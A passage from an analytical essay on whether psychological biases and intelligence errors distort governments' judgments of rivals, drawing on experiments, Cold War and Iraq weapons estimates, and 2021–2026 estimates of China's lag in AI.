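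Groups were just as susceptible to the biases as individuals, and neither hierarchical groups nor groups of equals reduced them significantly. Diverse groups showed about as much bias as more uniform ones and were slightly more prone to disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups are a cure-all for poor decisions. Kertzer suggested that Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected, and that discussion with others would probably not prevent him from doing so.

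A government worried about bias in its China policy should therefore not expect a larger or more varied committee to remove it. The results count less against Goldgeier and Tetlock's view that debate helps when leaders answer to democratic institutions and mistakes bring quick punishment, because members of an experimental group do not face voters or a public inquiry if they are wrong.

None of the three tendencies is irrational in itself. It is reasonable to consider who wrote a proposal, because a government that drafts a treaty knows which loopholes it needs. A rival that has done deliberate harm before may well be doing so again. Someone can reasonably prefer a gamble to a certain loss if losing $1,000 would feel hardly worse than losing $900. The experiments show that people respond to who makes a proposal or how a choice is described, but they do not show how strong a response the evidence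 would justify.

In an experiment on reactive devaluation that Kahneman and Renshon cite, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. The text was identical, but readers had some reason to look for a trap in a plan they thought was Palestinian, so the result doesn't clearly separate bias from caution. A stronger test for AI policy would be to give officials the same draft treaty, attributed to either the United States or China, along with an independent lawyer's finding that it contained no hidden advantage for either side. If officials trusted the lawyer and still rated the two versions differently, the difference would be much harder to defend as caution.

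### Whether strength makes people feel safer

Some experiments have found that feeling powerful makes people see more threats. A country with a large lead in AI might therefore become more suspicious of its rivals, even though it would seem to have less to fear from them.

In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour was six months from having a nuclear bomb. All of them read that the neighbour had a 10% chance of eventually using it against them. Some led a much stronger country than the neighbour, with a 90% chance of stopping the weapons programme by force. For the others, the two countries were similarly strong and force had a 10% chance of working. Those leading the stronger country rated the neighbour 0.25 points more threatening on a scale from 0 to 10, and their support for an attack was 0.26 points higher. Being stronger had a larger effect on people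 who already thought other countries had aggressive intentions towards China.

In a similar experiment with 1,434 US adults in May 2024, some participants led a country that was weaker than its neighbour and had only a 5% chance of a successful attack. The table compares them with participants who led the stronger country.

| Judgment | Increase among leaders of the stronger country | Scale |
|---|---|---|
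| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions | 0.24 | Seven points |
| Other countries nearby will soon develop nuclear weapons too | 0.15 | Seven points |
| The situation is urgent | 0.37 | Seven points |
| My assessment of the threat is correct | 0.45 | Ten points |
| I support an attack | 1.21 | Ten points |

The large increase in support for an attack can be explained without bias, because the attack was far more likely to work. The increase in perceived hostility is better evidence of bias, since all the participants read the same facts about the neighbour's motives. Even so, some may have reasoned that only an unusually aggressive country would provoke a much stronger one. A quarter-point increase on such a scale also cannot be converted into a probability, so it does not show whether power would push an official's estimate over the threshold for racing.

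One explanation is that powerful people rely more on intuition because they have less need to pay attention to others. In the American experiment, researchers tested this partly by asking participants whether risky military action now would be better than possible losses later. But a leader with a 90% chance of success has good reason to agree, so agreement is a doubtful sign of intuitive thinking. Another American experiment avoided this problem by putting some participants under time pressure as they considered a future crisis over Taiwan. Those under pressure were more likely than the others to see China as a serious threat with aggressive intentions, which supports a link between hasty thinking and suspicion.

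The pattern also appears outside experiments. In 2020, interviewers in Moscow questioned 245 members of the Russian elite, including legislators and people from the government, the military and the media. Those who thought that Russian power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. This held after accounting for membership of the ruling party. But the survey cannot show that a feeling of power caused the suspicion, since Russian state media may have encouraged both.

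American records from the Cold War fit the same pattern. A computer analysis of 300 volumes (more than 142 million words) measured which words tended to appear in similar contexts. Words for American strength were more closely associated with words for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong hostility than words for American weakness were. Officials may have seen more threats when they felt strong, but the association could also arise because military assessments naturally cover both sides' capabilities, or because officials stressed threats when they wanted money. The analysis also has no independent measure of the danger, so it cannot show that officials overrated it.

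In earlier experiments, by contrast, Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero found that people felt less threatened when their own side was militarily stronger. But if the newer results are right, they weaken the argument for racing now to have time for safety work later, because a government that gained a long lead might become more afraid of losing it and less willing to slow down.

### Separating beliefs from the costs of errors

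An experimenter can make one error more costly than the other without changing the evidence. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) did this in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, with 670 people at the University of Zurich. In each round, a die roll set a hidden colour, which had a one-in-three chance of being red and was otherwise blue. Each participant got a private hint that was right 60% of the time, then guessed the colour.

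In some sessions, a correct guess won 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3, whatever the colour. In others, the gain and loss were 6 francs if the colour was red. Missing red, which corresponds to missing a threat, was then twice as costly as a false alarm. This change raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%, although red was no more likely than before.

Most of that increase is what accurate reasoning would produce. The probability of red is 43% after a red hint and 25% after a blue hint. When both errors carry the same penalty, the threshold for guessing red is 50%, so a person who relies on the hint should always guess blue. When missing red carries twice the penalty of wrongly guessing red, the threshold falls to 33%, and they should guess red after every red hint. Red hints arrive about 47% of the time, so red guesses should rise by about 47 percentage points, compared with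 the 42-point rise in the experiment.

Participants guessed red rather more often than this benchmark in both conditions. Carelessness could explain some of the excess, as could copying, since some participants saw earlier guesses. Participants may also have overestimated the chance of red. The guesses alone are not enough to separate these explanations, because participants did not state how likely they thought red was.

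Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger a biased belief. Error management theory suggests that humans evolved to suspect hidden, hostile agents too readily. So the instructions for some participants described the gains and losses under red as rewards and punishments, as if someone were handing them out. The wording had no detectable effect on their guesses, though the researchers accept that it may have been too weak. A coloured state on a screen is also very different from a foreign government. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unequal costs can change choices, but poor evidence that people judge rivals without bias.

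In the paper's mathematical model, a bias in reading evidence does less lasting damage when the evidence is clearer. Suppose analysts think each sign of a rival's intentions is right 60% of the time, so an honest rival should look threatening 40% of the time. If a bias makes it look threatening 60% of the time, their estimate of its hostility will rise on average with every new sign, whatever it was at first. If they think each sign is right 90% of the time, an honest rival should look threatening only 10% of the time. If the same bias raises that to 30%, their estimate will on average rise when it is below 25% and fall when it is above. A bias is therefore likely to do more damage to estimates of China's intentions than to estimates of its strength, where the evidence is clearer.

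People can also agree on a mistake without being biased. When missing red carried a larger penalty and participants could see earlier guesses, some groups settled mostly on red and others mostly on blue, partly because of chance differences at the start. Participants were about 70 percentage points more likely to guess red when all earlier guesses were red than when none were, but only 23 points more likely to do so when their own hint was red. Twenty officials who agree that China is hostile may therefore be relying on only a few independent assessments.

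### What an experiment about AI rivals would need to measure

A version about AI would have to record participants' beliefs about a rival as well as their own choices. Suppose participants learn that 20 in every 100 possible rivals will cheat on an AI slowdown. They also see a satellite report that looks suspicious for 60% of cheats and 40% of honest rivals. After a suspicious report, the correct probability of cheating is 27%. Participants would estimate this probability, with a payment for accuracy, and then choose between racing and restraint.

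The experimenter would vary the harm from exploitation, so that the threshold was 11% for some choices and 50% for others. The experimenter would also vary the rival's name, between "China" and "Country B". Efferson and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, which changes something that should not affect the answer.

| What a participant does after a suspicious report | Most likely explanation |
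|---|---|
| Says 27%, and races only at the lower threshold | Cautious choice |
| Says 27% when exploitation does little harm and 50% when it does great harm | The participant counts the stakes twice |
| Says 27% for Country B and 50% for China | Biased belief about China |
| Says 27% but races at both thresholds | Neglect of the odds, or a strong dislike of betrayal |

Participants would have to trust that chance had decided whether the rival would cheat, regardless of the rival's name. Otherwise, a higher estimate of cheating for China might reflect real knowledge. The experiment should also include reassuring reports and a friendly country, because testing only for excessive suspicion would miss excessive trust. In Efferson and colleagues' model, a bias is easiest to detect when people start close to the truth, which is another reason to give participants the real odds.

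Researchers should ask participants separate questions about the rival's strength, its intentions and its likely response to a race. They should also include added misalignment risk in the payoffs and have participants estimate that risk, so that they can distinguish distrust of China from indifference to the danger of losing control.

Experiments on suspicion of rivals should include some officials, because experience reduces some biases but not others. People who often trade sports souvenirs show little tendency to overvalue things because they own them, but in one experiment professional financial analysts were as overconfident as students when making judgments about the analysts' own field.

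### Role-playing an AI race

Role-playing exercises come closer than surveys to the decisions governments would face. In Intelligence Rising, players take charge of governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years and describes AI races as destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but found it hard to keep them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

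These games can reveal problems that planners have missed, such as a treaty with no procedure for a disputed inspection, but they cannot show how likely a real race is. Even if every game had ended in a race, the rules might have been the reason. If the designers decide that the first team to build an advanced system wins permanently, racing may be the best move even for players who judge their rivals perfectly. Restraint looks better if the designers make advanced systems likely to escape control.

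The players also know that nobody will die. Some may race because it makes a livelier game, or cooperate because they know the organisers worry about AI safety. A few hours of play leave out most of the slow work of collecting intelligence, checking compliance and persuading a legislature. The earlier finding about people who imagined others' motives suggests that playing a rival's enemy might make officials more suspicious.

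Unlike real diplomacy, a game lets the organisers find out what each team intends. Before every round, each team could privately write down its plans and its estimate of the probability that the other team would cheat. Over enough games, the organisers could compare these estimates with how often teams cheated. Estimates that were much too high would be direct evidence of biased beliefs within the game, though players' ability to judge one another's intentions would still be a weak guide to how well American officials judge Beijing's.

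## Security officials' judgments checked against the facts

Checking officials' estimates against the facts tests for biased beliefs more directly than studying their policies, because a hawkish policy may reflect only caution. If analysts forecast that a rival will build 500 missiles and it builds 4, they overestimated the rival, however high the stakes were.

A single probability is harder to check than a count. A general who gives a battle a 70% chance of success and then loses it may have judged badly or been unlucky. An observer needs many judgments to tell the difference, but officials seldom state probabilities, and their most important judgments are often secret. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, avoided these problems by surveying officials.

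### What 1,894 officials thought they knew

Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials at military colleges in the United States and Canada, the NATO Defense College and a Norwegian intelligence school. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and about three-quarters were serving military officers. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

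The officials were far too confident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A group of 775 people recruited online took the same survey as one class of American officials and were about as overconfident.

Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, with a true statement counted as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A 90% estimate scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence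 cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

The officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. To check that the wording did not cause this, Friedman randomly gave officials one of two opposite versions of the same question. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions, their sum averaged 110% and exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

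Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, by which he means false statements that officials judge likely to be true. Such statements can be reassuring, so the term does not imply that officials overrate threats. Suppose one group of officials puts the chance that China will break an AI agreement at 25%, while another puts the chance that China will keep it at 85%. The answers add up to 110%, as in the survey. If the US should race when the chance of cheating is above 20%, the first group's answer supports racing and the second's, which implies a 15% chance, does not. Yet the groups may trust China equally and differ only in the question they answered.

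The effect could still favour hawks in practice, because intelligence agencies usually have to look for threats. Friedman's example is the American debate in 2002 over aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing. Analysts asked how likely it was that Iraq was building nuclear weapons, and concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes were actually for conventional rockets, and comparing the two explanations from the start might have helped.

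A little training reduced the overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been too sure and that almost all would have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of the 643 officials who did not read this, but still worse than answering 50% to everything. Nearly all of the improvement came from stating less extreme probabilities, so there is little sign that the training helped officials tell true statements from false ones.

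Less confidence would not necessarily make policy less hawkish. Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% judgment as closer to 60%, and a 10% judgment as closer to 40%. In one of the earlier examples, the threshold for racing is a 21% chance of cheating. An official who lowers the estimate from 90% to 60% still races, while one who raises it from 10% to 40% switches from restraint to racing. The advice would restrain hawks only if the threshold were above 60%. Whether it makes estimates more accurate also depends on how many of the statements in the survey were true. If only five in a hundred governments cheat on agreements, raising every 10% estimate to 40% will make the estimates less accurate.

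Friedman's survey recorded quick, intuitive answers, whereas intelligence agencies take more care. He cites Mandel and Barnes's study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts about the Middle East, which were not confident enough. Miller's study of 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons found considerable overconfidence at first and improvement later. So the survey is strong evidence that officials' first impressions are too certain, but weaker evidence about finished intelligence reports. It does not measure whether either kind of judgment exaggerates threats, which would require estimates about a rival.

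### Soviet missiles, overrated and then underrated

American estimates of Soviet forces can be checked because analysts could later count the weapons. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff writes that when information was poor, intelligence agencies often deliberately leaned towards the worst plausible case. They reasoned that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead the country to prepare more than it needed to.

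This applies the smoke-alarm argument to the estimate instead of the decision, so policymakers who added their own margin of safety would count the stakes twice. Garthoff notes that the choice between preparing for the most likely threat and the most dangerous one belonged to policymakers, but nobody ever asked them directly to make it.

The estimates could be badly wrong. Between 1955 and 1957, the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but it never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, they forecast that it would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

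The errors arose partly because the evidence could support opposite conclusions. The Soviet Union stopped testing these missiles for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile worked and was being deployed. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected unsolved technical problems. Even so, the CIA's forecasts of missile numbers remained much too high, while the Army's and Navy's were lower and more accurate.

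Satellite photographs led US intelligence agencies to lower their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers in 1961. The agencies had estimated 50 to 100 launchers for the middle of that year. A document published by the State Department records that opinions ranged from "a few" to 125, and that the official figure now looked too high. In September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25. Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50.

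The revision is some evidence against a fixed belief in Soviet strength, since most of the agencies changed their estimate sharply after getting better information. It was only partly reassuring, because the new evidence supported their existing estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within range of Europe. The agencies also still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred intercontinental launchers as soon as practicable. That judgment was closer to the truth, because the Soviet intercontinental force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965 and then grew rapidly.

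American forecasts underestimated that growth. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) compared 51 long-range predictions of Soviet forces with what the Soviet Union deployed. The predictions came from the US Defense Secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1972, and each gave a range.

| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Times the midpoint was too high | Average midpoint as a share of the real number |
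|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the high end of the range exceeded the real number only nine times in 51. The table understates the error because the totals include launchers that the Soviet Union had already built or started when the Secretary made the prediction. Without those launchers, the number of intercontinental missiles grew about three times as much as the midpoints implied.

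Wohlstetter suggests two reasons why officials underestimated the Soviet Union's future strength. Embarrassment over the missile gap encouraged them to err toward low estimates. Many Americans also believed that a force able to destroy a few cities was enough to deter an attack, and they underestimated Soviet aims because they assumed that Soviet leaders thought so too. In 1965, for example, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear force as large as America's.

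The 51 predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. They came from two Defense Secretaries and covered overlapping years, so one mistaken idea about Soviet aims could have produced most of the errors. Wohlstetter also used the Secretary's public and classified statements instead of the intelligence reports, partly because the statements gave precise numbers and the Secretary used them to justify budgets. But the Secretary had claimed that the high end of his range was above the highest intelligence estimate. If so, the intelligence forecasts were even lower.

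Critics disputed that underestimates were typical. An article in The New York Review of Books replied that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the experts' worst case and that officials had usually overestimated the danger. Wohlstetter's figures are better evidence for the 1960s than this general claim. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* also concludes that intelligence forecasters of the time underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles.

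The critics have a better case for the 1970s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that some American projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 warheads on intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union declared 6,612 for the START arms treaty, as of September 1990. American planners feared that these missiles could destroy most American ones in a surprise attack, but Podvig concludes that this "window of vulnerability" never existed.

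American intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet forces in the late 1950s, underestimated them in the 1960s and overestimated them again in the 1970s, which looks more like overcorrection than a constant bias toward alarm. Some of the underestimation in the 1960s may have come from ignoring the effects of American policy. The United States had expanded its missile force partly out of fear of a missile gap, and Soviet leaders then tried to match it. Garthoff says the agencies hardly ever considered that Soviet forces might be a reaction to American ones. Wohlstetter would dispute a simple action-and-reaction account, since a large enough threat can also persuade a government that competing is futile.

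### Estimating whether the Soviet Union would attack

Analysts could not learn Soviet intentions from photographs. In November 1950, a few months after North Korea invaded the South, CIA analysts drafted their first estimate on the subject, warning of a grave danger of war and predicting that Soviet strength relative to the West would peak in about 1952. Other estimates between 1946 and 1952 described what the Soviet Union could do in a worst case, usually a year and a half or two years ahead, and Garthoff observes that this date kept moving into the future. The agencies did not conclude until January 1952, and then cautiously, that a deliberate Soviet attack was unlikely that year.

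An official estimate could also differ from what the analysts thought. In April 1950, the CIA judged that even having 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau objected, and in early June the CIA gave way under pressure. The Korean War began more than two weeks later, so it could not have caused the change. Checking the June estimate against the facts would therefore show that the government was wrong, but not necessarily that the CIA analysts' own beliefs were biased.

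### Weapons that stayed hidden

Soviet biological weapons are a clearer case of a missed threat. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided no routine inspections. The Soviet government violated the treaty by secretly expanding its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later put its staff at more than 30,000.

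In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American officials suspected a leak and accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. Their suspicion was justified, but they underestimated the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

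On the Soviet side, Alibek writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed the American biological weapons programme was continuing in secret, although President Nixon had ended it in 1969. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. If Soviet leaders shared his belief, they were cheating partly because they wrongly thought the United States was cheating too. The United States, meanwhile, underestimated the extent of Soviet cheating. Inspections might have corrected both mistakes.

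American officials both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's nuclear programme within about a decade. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official American study, found that the list of bombing targets contained only two nuclear sites when the war began in January 1991. United Nations inspectors later identified more than twenty. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, including one from the 1940s that Western analysts had not expected anyone to use.

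In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it did not find the evidence for a revived programme compelling. After the invasion, the American government set up the Iraq Survey Group to search for the weapons. The group concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no concerted effort to restart it.

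Analysts had missed so much in 1991 that they had reason to trust their evidence less the next time. They knew Iraq could hide a programme from them, so a gap in the evidence was less reassuring. That knowledge would have justified a higher estimate than the visible signs alone supported, but it did not make the aluminium tubes any more likely to be for centrifuges.

### Whether bad news counts for too much

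The Cold War and Iraq cases include errors in both directions, but Johnson and Tierney (2019) argue in *Bad World* that governments lean towards overrating threats. They trace this to negativity bias, the tendency for bad information to affect people more strongly than equally good information. For example, people find an angry face among happy ones faster than a happy face among angry ones. In another study, the median participant said a murderer would have to save 25 lives, at the risk of his own, to be forgiven.

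Johnson and Tierney think states treat one another in much the same way. For instance, the Soviet Union cut its conventional forces in the 1950s and 1960s, but this did not persuade Washington that Soviet motives had improved. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Americans found new dangers to worry about. In a 2009 survey of members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, 69% thought the world was at least as dangerous for the United States as it was during the Cold War.

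They reject the idea that exaggerating threats is sensible caution, for two reasons. First, the exaggeration is so strong that it harms the states concerned, by causing arms races and missed chances for peace. Second, if leaders were exaggerating as a strategy, the archives should contain evidence of that decision, but little or none has emerged.

Garthoff's account is a problem for the second reason. He describes intelligence professionals who leaned towards the worst case because they thought it prudent. Johnson and Tierney mainly have national leaders in mind, but leaders read these professionals' estimates. An inflated estimate therefore need not come from an unconscious bias, though that doesn't make it sensible to inflate one.

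Johnson and Tierney also say that scholars have written a great deal about exaggerated threats but almost nothing about a general tendency to underestimate them. They say clear cases of underestimation are rare, and they dispute even the most famous one, Neville Chamberlain's policy towards Hitler. British officials overestimated the damage that German bombing would do by a factor of 25, and some historians think Chamberlain was buying time to rearm. On that view, fear of Germany's strength helped produce a policy that looks like trust in its intentions.

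Johnson draws a different lesson from the same period in his book *Strategic Instincts* (2020), arguing that biases psychologists usually treat as defects can serve states well. According to Max Beilby's review for Ethical Systems, *Can Geopolitical Decision-Making Benefit from a Little Bias?*, Johnson thinks Britain suffered from too little of the fundamental attribution error. Chamberlain attributed Hitler's demands to Germany's situation, especially the restrictions imposed after the First World War, while Winston Churchill attributed them to Hitler's aims. If more leaders had been inclined to blame character, Johnson argues, Britain might have resisted sooner and avoided the war's worst atrocities.

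The argument works for Hitler because he was in fact hostile. A leader who always assumes hostility will also misjudge every harmless rival. In the simplest version of the earlier example, this habit is worthwhile only if more than one-ninth of rivals are hostile. A leader with accurate beliefs would do at least as well, and could still cooperate when the evidence of good faith was strong.

Beilby writes that evidence of Hitler's real intentions was mounting while Chamberlain continued to give him the benefit of the doubt. If so, Chamberlain's error was failing to update his view. A bias towards suspicion might have offset that error, but he could have reached Churchill's conclusion without one by paying attention to the evidence. Johnson accepts that such biases do harm in excess, when suspicion turns into paranoia. He thinks Japan's extreme contempt for Americans distorted its military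 planning in the Second World War.

### What the famous cases leave out

Historians tend to write about estimates that proved badly wrong, and rarely about near misses such as an estimate of 40 aircraft when the rival had 42. Wohlstetter complained that many academics had tried to explain one overestimate, the missile gap, while the longer run of underestimates went almost unnoticed. Pearl Harbor and the Soviet biological weapons programme attract attention as underestimates. Counting well-known failures is therefore a poor way to tell which kind of error is more common. Researchers get closer to an answer by scoring every judgment in a series, as Miller did with nuclear proliferation.

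Garthoff's full list of errors in 1950s estimates includes both overestimates and underestimates, so citing only some of them can give a very different picture. Besides heavy bombers and missiles, American agencies overestimated Soviet submarines and fighter aircraft, and expected a Soviet aircraft carrier force in the mid-1950s. But they underestimated Soviet military spending, medium bombers, uranium production and, early in the decade, the number of soldiers. He says none of these lesser errors had an important influence on policy. The overestimates of heavy bombers and missiles did, and the public argument about them may be why people remember the decade as one of exaggerated fear.

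Knowing the outcome also distorts judgments of whether an estimate was reasonable. In an experiment Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended judged that ending more likely than people who weren't told, whichever ending they were given. Knowing that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction can distort judgments of the 2002 estimate in the same way. Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

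A fairer review would disguise the country and the outcome, give analysts only the evidence available at the time, and ask them to estimate the probability that the country had the weapons. If they estimated 60% and the original report gave 90%, the report was overconfident on that evidence, even if the weapons had been found.

The historical record is hard to judge mainly because acting on a warning can remove the evidence that it was right. The Soviet Union did not attack in 1952. Either the 1950 estimate exaggerated the danger, or the Western rearmament that followed deterred an attack. If Britain and France had forced Hitler to retreat in 1936, historians might now cite that crisis as an example of threat inflation.

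Deterrence does not explain some of the errors. The Soviet Union stopped at four missiles, rather than the 500 forecast, because its leaders had decided to wait for a better missile, not because American firmness frightened them. Outside pressure matters more in the case of Iraq, where war, inspections and sanctions ended a nuclear programme. The absence of a weapon in 2003 shows that the 2002 estimate was wrong, but not that the danger before 1991 was imaginary.

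Archives can sometimes show which of the two explanations is right, since a deterred attacker should have left plans, orders or arguments about whether to go ahead. Jervis reads the Soviet evidence as showing that leaders did not seriously contemplate an unprovoked, all-out attack after 1950, which counts against the deterrence explanation for the estimates of general war. Such records usually become available decades too late to help the government that has to decide, and a regime that avoided writing down its plans might leave no records of them.

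## Estimates of China's AI progress and aims checked against later evidence

Estimates of China's strength in AI are easier to check than estimates of Soviet missiles were, because researchers can test many Chinese models within days of their release. But China's aims are as hard to observe as Soviet aims were.

A convenient measure of China's strength in AI is its lag, or how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

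### American claims between 2021 and 2025

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, appears twice in the table below because he also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018.

| Date | Claim | Later evidence | Estimate of China's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | The National Security Commission: China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade | American developers still lead in late 2026 | Too early to judge |
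| October 2021 | Nicolas Chaillan, former software chief of the US Air Force: the contest is already over, and China will win | The same | Too high |
| February 2024 | Industry insiders: Chinese companies are at least a year behind | Some Chinese models roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 by June, 15 months after its release | About right |
| May 2024 | Schmidt: China is two or three years behind | The same | Too low |
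| January 2025 | A common reaction to DeepSeek: China has caught up | In December, DeepSeek's newest model scored lower than an American model from April | Too high |

The National Security Commission's warning is hard to test even in principle. The Commission said that China could overtake the United States if trends did not change, and American policy then changed. If China is still behind in 2031, the Commission can credit its warning for that outcome.

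The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a separate body that advises Congress, collected several of the other estimates in its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter also describes an early false alarm. In 2021, Forbes called a Chinese model, WuDao 2.0, "bigger, stronger, faster" because it had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3. Three specialists replied that extra parameters do not make a model better without matching increases in data and computing power.

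By 2024, the errors had shifted to underestimating China's progress. Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, said in April that Chinese firms were at least two years behind. He underestimated them despite having inside knowledge and an interest in praising Chinese AI.

Resource totals were not much help in estimating China's AI progress. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) counted 9,500 AI companies in the United States and 1,944 in China, and found that the American companies had attracted about seven times as much investment. Someone relying on those totals would not have expected one small Chinese company to come close to the frontier five months later. Other totals make China look stronger than it is. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips needed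 to turn it into computing power. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian also responds to the fear that Chinese researchers are going home, noting that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

### DeepSeek as a test of the forecasts

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka later found that R1 was 130 days behind the first American model to score at least as well. Eleven months before R1's release, the insiders had estimated the lag at a year or more.

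The insiders' estimate that China was a year behind was right for February 2024, but it was a mistake to treat it as a forecast that the lag would stay the same. A government that planned a slowdown on that basis would have thought it had about three times as long as it did.

Then opinion swung too far the other way. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recalls that everyone was suddenly saying China had caught up, and it considers that half right. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139.3 and OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, scored 141.0, a difference well within the margin of error. So it was reasonable in January 2025 to think the two countries were close. But DeepSeek's V3.2, released that December, scored 144.6, which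 was below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in April.

Test scores may also have overstated R1's abilities. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas two Chinese models from 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

R1 is a poor test of whether hawks in particular judge badly. People who had called China a close competitor were more accurate than those who had felt safe. R1 also surprised some doves, who had thought the United States could safely slow down partly because it had a comfortable lead. And R1 revealed little about the Chinese government's plans, because a private company built it.

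### How large the gap is now

In 2026 many headlines gave the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg's research arm that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. Stanford University's AI Index had already called it "effectively closed", according to Tech Jack Solutions.

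These percentages depend on the scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one widely used index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That puts the Chinese model 28% behind. On the older index that Raschka uses to compare models from different years, the same two models scored 368 and 337 in early December, a gap of 8%.

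Measuring the lag in time avoids this problem but creates others. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released, compared with 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for R1. These release-day figures can make China's progress in catching up look steadier than it is, because the lag is smallest on the day a Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one does. By 3 December, the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days.

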